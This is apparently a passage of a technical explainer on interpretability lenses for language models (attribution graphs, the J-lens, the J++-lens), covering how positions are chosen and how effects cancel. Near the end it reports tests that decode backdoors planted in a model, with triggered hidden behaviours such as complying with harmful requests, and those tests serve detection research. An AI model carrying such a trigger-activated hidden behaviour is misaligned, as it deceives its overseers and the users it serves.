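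Adding the error terms back makes the outputs match, but it doesn't explain where the errors came from, because error nodes have no incoming edges. In one prompt that used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show how those words led to the features behind the model's refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by switching features off in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects on later features. This supports using influence to choose nodes, but less strongly than it may seem, because the researchers also kept attention frozen during the tests. They point out that direct effects are then almost certain to match the graph. The tests are therefore mainly useful for checking whether indirect effects match too.

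Those later effects are less accurate. When Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both the original model and the replacement, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The errors grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the changes. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is partly responsible, because the original model rescales a vector that has grown and the replacement doesn't.

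### Inactive features and attention

A feature can matter because it is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and features for familiar names that suppress them. If those features are suppressed by mistake, the model may invent an answer. The graph for that answer leaves out the suppressed features, although a researcher needs to explain why they are inactive. Restricting the Jacobian to active features is still exact, because the omitted entries are zero, but it leaves the explanation incomplete.

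The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about a familiar name, Michael Jordan, and an invented one, Michael Batkin, and looking at every feature active in at least one of the two. This works when someone can think of a suitable second prompt, but it isn't a general way to search millions of inactive features.

Frozen attention causes problems even when every important feature is active. In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because attention locates the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word after it. The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise shows information coming from answer B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen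 and colleagues say their graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases.

Including the missing effects brings back much of the computation. An attention score depends on a query vector at one position and a key vector at the position it attends to, so features contribute to the score in pairs. With 88 active features at each position, there are up to 7,744 pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, now offers graphs from the OpenMOSS group that include sparse attention features and trace how attention scores arise.

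## Which positions enter the average

The J-lens averages effects over source positions, target positions and prompts, but not every position has to be weighted equally. For example, the first token of a text behaves unlike the rest, and activations usually affect nearby outputs more than distant ones. Researchers have tried leaving some positions out, mostly to improve the lens, because few of these choices save much computation.

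### What each choice saves

Since each backward pass covers all source positions, discarding some of them afterwards changes the estimate but saves no passes.

The start of a prompt is a small exception. An activation can't affect earlier positions, so the gradients for token 17 and later don't depend on any path through the first 16 tokens. For a 128-token prompt, a program can treat those 16 tokens as fixed and run the backward pass through the other 112, which saves about an eighth of the computation.

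Shortening the prompt from 128 tokens to 64 halves the compute, but it also makes the lens give more weight to immediate effects. In a prompt of T tokens, the average distance between source and target is (T − 1)/3, so it falls from about 42 tokens to 21. The share of pairs whose source and target are the same position rises from 1.6% to 3.1%.

Although some choices have shortcuts, choosing target positions separately for each source position usually requires more passes, because a pass that sums over targets can't separate their contributions afterwards.

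One option is to keep only the effect of each activation on its own position. Under the causal mask, effects can't move back to earlier positions, so every path from a position to itself stays at that position. Blocking the gradients that cross between positions therefore gives these effects exactly, for all sources, in one pass per coordinate. Subtracting them from the totals computed without blocking gives the effects on later positions only, but this requires a second set of passes.

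Weights that shrink by a constant factor with distance need no extra passes. In the earlier three-token example, token 1 had effects of 1.0, 0.5 and −0.3 on the three targets, and token 2 had effects of 0.9 and 0.3 on the last two. Suppose each further step should count half as much. The program gives the targets weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For token 1, the pass returns the intended sum, 1.0 + 0.25 − 0.075 = 1.175. For token 2, it returns 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.525, and doubling that gives the intended sum, 0.9 + 0.15 = 1.05.

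| Choice, for Llama-3.1-8B and one 128-token prompt | Backward passes | Operations, relative to the ordinary fit |
|---|---|---|
| All causal pairs | 4,096 | 1 |
| Discard some sources afterwards | 4,096 | 1 |
| Cut the prompt to 64 tokens | 4,096 | about 0.5 |
| Same-position effects only | 4,096 | about 1 |
| Later positions only | 8,192 | about 2 |
| Weights that halve with each step | 4,096 | 1 |
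| An arbitrary set of pairs | up to 524,288 | up to 128 |

### Same-position effects and later effects

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the average to the same position and to later positions on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same-position version is closer to the logit lens, while the later-positions version isolates what an activation makes available to the rest of the text. They found that performance was fairly consistent across the variants.

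Yan and colleagues found larger differences in Qwen3-8B, using lenses fitted on 200 prompts. They used the same six kinds of task but measured recall differently, by counting every combination of layer and position where an intermediate concept is among the lens's top ten tokens. They also measured next-token agreement, which is the number of consecutive layers, counting back from the output, where the lens's top token is the correct next token.

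| Pairs in the average | Concept recall | Next-token agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| All except same position | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Same-position pairs are only a few percent of the total, but a lens made from them alone kept 91% of the recall. Removing them lowered recall by a fifth. Both the lens's concepts and its next-token predictions got worse, though Yan and colleagues had hoped to keep the concepts and drop only the predictions.

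The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Gurnee and colleagues' measure uses one position per prompt and counts a concept in full if it appears at any layer, so a variant can lose the concept in many layers without scoring worse. Yan and colleagues' count would fall with each layer lost. The studies also used very different models. Neither result shows which measure matters more to someone reading the lens.

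### Keeping the strongest pairs

Yan and colleagues also selected pairs of positions by their Jacobian energy, the squared size of the Jacobian from one position to the other. A small share of the pairs accounts for most of the energy, especially in later layers. In many of the strongest pairs, the source and target positions are close together. Others form lines when plotted, because some source positions affect many later positions and some target positions depend on many earlier ones.

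They then fitted lenses using only the strongest pairs:

| Pairs kept | Concept recall | Next-token agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |

Keeping 10% or 20% of the pairs raised average recall by about 18%. With 20%, recall on the multilingual task rose from 40.07 to 48.40, which accounts for about 40% of the total improvement, while recall on multi-step facts fell slightly. The results come from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as in progress.

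The filter is meant to remove the weaker pairs as noise, but it may be removing a consistent bias. Independent noise would largely cancel in an average over 200 prompts, and each weak pair contributes little anyway. Small effects that always favour the same common words would not cancel.

The filter takes far more computation than the ordinary fit. Computing the energy of every pair exactly requires separate passes for each target, which means 128 times as many passes for a 128-token prompt. Random probes could estimate the energies with fewer passes, because they estimate norms well. But the program would still need 4,096 passes for each target in a selected pair, which is nearly every target if the same-position pairs are among the strongest.

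An approximation that takes less compute would combine distance weights, which keep the nearby pairs, with extra passes for a few important targets. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### The first tokens

Gurnee and colleagues tried several rules for excluding unusual positions on Sonnet 4.5. They excluded the first several tokens of each sequence so that the model had some context at the remaining positions. They also tried excluding positions where the residual stream had an unusually large norm, and positions where the next token was not a letter or number, since predicting punctuation has more to do with structure than meaning. Excluding the first tokens or the positions before punctuation gave no meaningful improvement.

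According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Anthropic's published code leaves out the first 16 positions. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* leaves out the first four. Skipping these positions as sources also removes them as targets, because only the skipped tokens could have affected them.

The choice mattered much more in the failed replication on GPT-2 mentioned earlier. The researcher fitted J-lenses to GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and checked where each layer's lens ranked the model's own most likely next token. The test used 60 prompts that were not part of the fit. The table shows the median rank, averaged over the early layers:

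| Initial tokens skipped | Average of the early layers' median ranks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8,320 |
| 16 | 1,937 |
| 32 | 408 |

Skipping 32 tokens improved the rank by a factor of 20, but the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43.

This is weak evidence against the J-lens in general. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards, and the first fit used only 30 prompts. Anthropic's own J-lens did worse than the logit lens on next-token recovery, the measure used here. The logit lens also works particularly well on GPT-2, as the researchers who introduced the tuned lens had noted.

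Several checks support the replication despite those limits. Refitting with 150 prompts barely changed the results, and the gradients matched finite differences to within about one part in a million. The researcher also tested predictions of tokens up to five positions later, which is closer to the J-lens's purpose. At layer 9, the J-lens gave the correct later tokens a log-probability about 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, and a difference of 8 nats makes a token about 3,000 times less probable.

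However, this second test also compares the lens with one particular continuation, while the J-lens averages over many contexts. Log-probability heavily penalises a lens that is confident about the wrong token, even if the right one ranks fairly high. The replication didn't test whether the J-lens would find hidden intermediate concepts in GPT-2.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

The first tokens may distort the average because many models use them as attention sinks. At each position, an attention head's weights have to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Models often learn to put the spare weight on the first token, where it does little harm.

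Sinks tend to have massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates of the residual stream that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest (Ostrow et al.).

A massive activation could affect the Jacobian in opposite ways before and after the layer that creates it. Before that layer, a small change in the first token's activation might change the huge value a lot, which gives very large derivatives. If one source has an entry of 500 and the other 127 have entries of 0.1, the average is about 4.0 instead of 0.1. After that layer, the vector is very long, and the normalisation in each later layer divides by its length. A small change then barely affects what those layers compute, so the Jacobian stays close to the identity.

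The GPT-2 replication provides some support for this explanation. The researcher kept only the largest 1% of the lens's entries, and most of these were tied to two of GPT-2's three known outlier coordinates. The reduced lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but only by predicting filler. Across all 60 prompts, it gave only nine different top tokens, such as commas and spaces, which are common enough to rank well on a next-token test whatever the prompt. Part of the improvement from skipping tokens could have the same cause.

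Sinks are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. They usually occupy the first token or first few tokens, so skipping 16 tokens should remove nearly all of their influence. Yet the rank improved almost fivefold again when the researcher skipped 32 instead of 16.

Another possible cause is that the code sums over all targets, and early sources have more of them. In a 128-token prompt, the first 16 sources are an eighth of the positions but supply 23% of the source-target pairs, and the first 32 are a quarter of the positions but supply 44%. Skipping the first 32 tokens also lowers the average distance between source and target from 42 tokens to 32. That shifts the lens towards immediate effects, which should help on a next-token test.

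Skipping only the first token would help separate these explanations. The sink would be the likely cause if most of the improvement remained, but the number and distance of the targets would be a more plausible cause if the improvement disappeared.

Either explanation fits the Sonnet 4.5 results. The improvement in GPT-2 was in early layers, and a test that accepts a concept from any layer would hardly detect a change there.

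### The last position and prompts of unequal length

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* gives two reasons for leaving out the last source position. That position has no next token in the text, and it is the only source that affects just one target, itself. Its total Jacobian is therefore close to the identity, because the residual stream carries the activation forward with only a few additions from the layers.

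The first reason is mainly a convention, since the J-lens differentiates the model's output and never uses the actual next token. The second is a matter of degree, because the second-to-last source has only two targets. In a 128-token prompt, the last position is less than 1% of the sources, so dropping it should change the matrix only slightly. In a ten-token prompt with the first four tokens skipped, it would be one of six sources.

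The same notes recommend averaging over positions within each prompt first, then over prompts. The alternative is to pool all the positions and average once. Suppose one prompt has 123 usable positions and an average entry of 1, and another has 23 usable positions and an average entry of 3:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average each prompt, then the prompts | (1 + 3) / 2 | 2 |
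| Pool all positions | (123 × 1 + 23 × 3) / 146 | 1.32 |

Pooling gives the longer prompt more than five times as much weight. This weighting is inappropriate because positions in one text share a subject and a style, so they are not independent samples. Averaging within each prompt first prevents a few long documents from dominating the overall average.

However, it doesn't remove the extra weight that longer prompts get from the sum over targets, so cutting all prompts to the same length is still safer.

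### Sorting positions into clusters

The rules so far either keep a position or drop it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens instead weights positions differently depending on their kind. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that it does this because the ordinary average mixes positions where the model is doing very different things. Some positions have noisy Jacobians, and others have Jacobians that point to tokens unrelated to what the activation represents.

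The lens is therefore a weighted sum of the average Jacobians of its eight clusters, which come from k-means, a method that groups vectors lying close together:

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

If each weight equals the cluster's share of the positions, this is the ordinary average. The J++-lens instead fits the weights on questions with a known intermediate step. For example, if a prompt asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should show "heart". The fit uses only questions that the model answers correctly.

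Negative weights let one cluster's matrix cancel an error in another's. Suppose an activation should promote a content word. One cluster's matrix gives the content word a score of 1 and a comma a score of 2, and another cluster's matrix gives them 0 and 2. A plain average gives the content word 0.5 and the comma 2, so the comma scores higher. Weights of 1 and −1 give the content word 1 and the comma 0, so the content word scores higher.

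For its modified backward pass, the J++-lens uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which replaces some derivatives with rules for dividing up a value. *R-Lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes rules of this kind for transformers:

- The normalisation factor stays fixed during the backward pass.
- The activation function's slope becomes its output divided by its input. For the common SiLU function at an input of 2, the output is about 1.76, so this slope is 0.88, while the true derivative is 1.09.
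- When the model multiplies two branches together, each branch gets half of the gradient.

These rules help because a lens multiplies its matrix by the whole activation rather than by a small change in it. For the earlier example of f(h) = h² at h = 3, the derivative times h gives 18, twice the correct value. If each of the two factors of h gets half of its usual gradient, the result is 9. The matrix is then no longer a true Jacobian, so it predicts the effect of a small change less accurately.

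The fitted lens has one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes the same computation as with the J-lens. Fitting takes more memory, because the program has to keep eight matrices per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 17 gigabytes across all 32 layers, compared with 2.1 gigabytes for the J-lens.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared a J++-lens fitted on 64 prompts with a J-lens they had fitted on 300. The J++-lens decoded the weight changes left by backdoors better, despite using fewer prompts. It ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, and in 11 of the 12 it ranked such a word higher than the J-lens did.

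The results were mixed when they decoded the average difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text. The table gives the best rank of a relevant word, with lower numbers being better:

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking about whales, set off by a code | 131 | 22 | 2 |
| Talking about whales, set off by classical music | 61 | 67 | 40 |
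| Complying with harmful requests | 1,540 | 4,389 | 3,731 |
| Criticising Elon Musk | 2,209 | 2,572 | 2,126 |

The backdoor tests are a reasonable check on the fitted weights, because the weights were fitted on questions unrelated to backdoors. But the J++-lens differs from the J-lens in its clusters, its labelled examples and its backward pass, and these comparisons don't show how much each change contributed. They also cover only one 4-billion-parameter model. Testing a J-lens with the LRP backward pass but no clusters would show whether sorting the positions is worthwhile.

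### Effects that cancel

However a researcher chooses the positions, effects that change sign can still cancel in the average. Ostrow and colleagues' three factors, mentioned earlier, measure how much of the effect of an activation direction v survives. Let K be the Jacobian in one context at one lag, meaning the distance from source to target. Let G be the average of K over lags in that context, and J the average of G over contexts. They define

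magnitude = average of ‖Kv‖

lag coherence = average of ‖Gv‖ / average of ‖Kv‖

context coherence = ‖Jv‖ / average of ‖Gv‖

Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying all three quantities gives ‖Jv‖, because the other terms cancel.

Their proof that this has little to do with how much activations vary uses a model with two directions. The first always has the same effect. The second has an equally large effect, but its sign alternates from one lag to the next and also depends on the context. With an effect size of 2:

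| Context | Lag | Effect of direction 1 | Effect of direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| **Average** | | **2** | **0** |

The lens keeps only the first direction, although both matter equally for any single output. It does so even if activations hardly vary along that direction. If their variance along the second direction is 100 times larger, the lens keeps only about 1% of the total variance.

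An energy filter wouldn't help, because energy is a squared size and so doesn't depend on the sign. In every row of the table, the two directions contribute the same energy.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained to track three hidden states, each moving around a ring. In one experiment, one state stayed still, another moved a quarter of the way around the ring per token, and the third moved halfway. Faster movement makes an activation's effects rotate from token to token, so they partly cancel. As the theory predicts, the lens ranked the stationary state first and the fastest one last. This ranking held in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

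Context coherence matched the theory less closely. A state whose meaning flipped at random between contexts should have had a coherence of zero, but its coherence in the transformers was much higher. The theory predicts the order of the directions better than their exact strengths, and these tests cover only toy models.

Some of this cancellation is intentional, since the J-lens is meant to leave out effects specific to one prompt. However, the average can't be used to distinguish a coincidence in one text from a concept whose effect always depends on context, such as a negation that reverses whatever follows it.

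Different position weights can recover some effects that cancel across lags. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that weight each lag by a wave of a chosen frequency to pick up effects that rotate at that frequency. In their toy models, different frequencies revealed different hidden states. Like the halving weights above, these weights are the product of one factor for the target position and one for the source position, so a fit takes at most two sets of passes.

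For the second direction in the table, alternating weights of −1 and 1 give an average effect of 2 in context A and −2 in context B. The effects no longer cancel within a context, but they still cancel between contexts, and no choice of lag weights can prevent that. Clusters could separate the contexts during fitting if their activations differ enough. But the J++-lens then combines the clusters into one matrix, which gives this direction the same effect in both contexts, so the sign is wrong in at least one.
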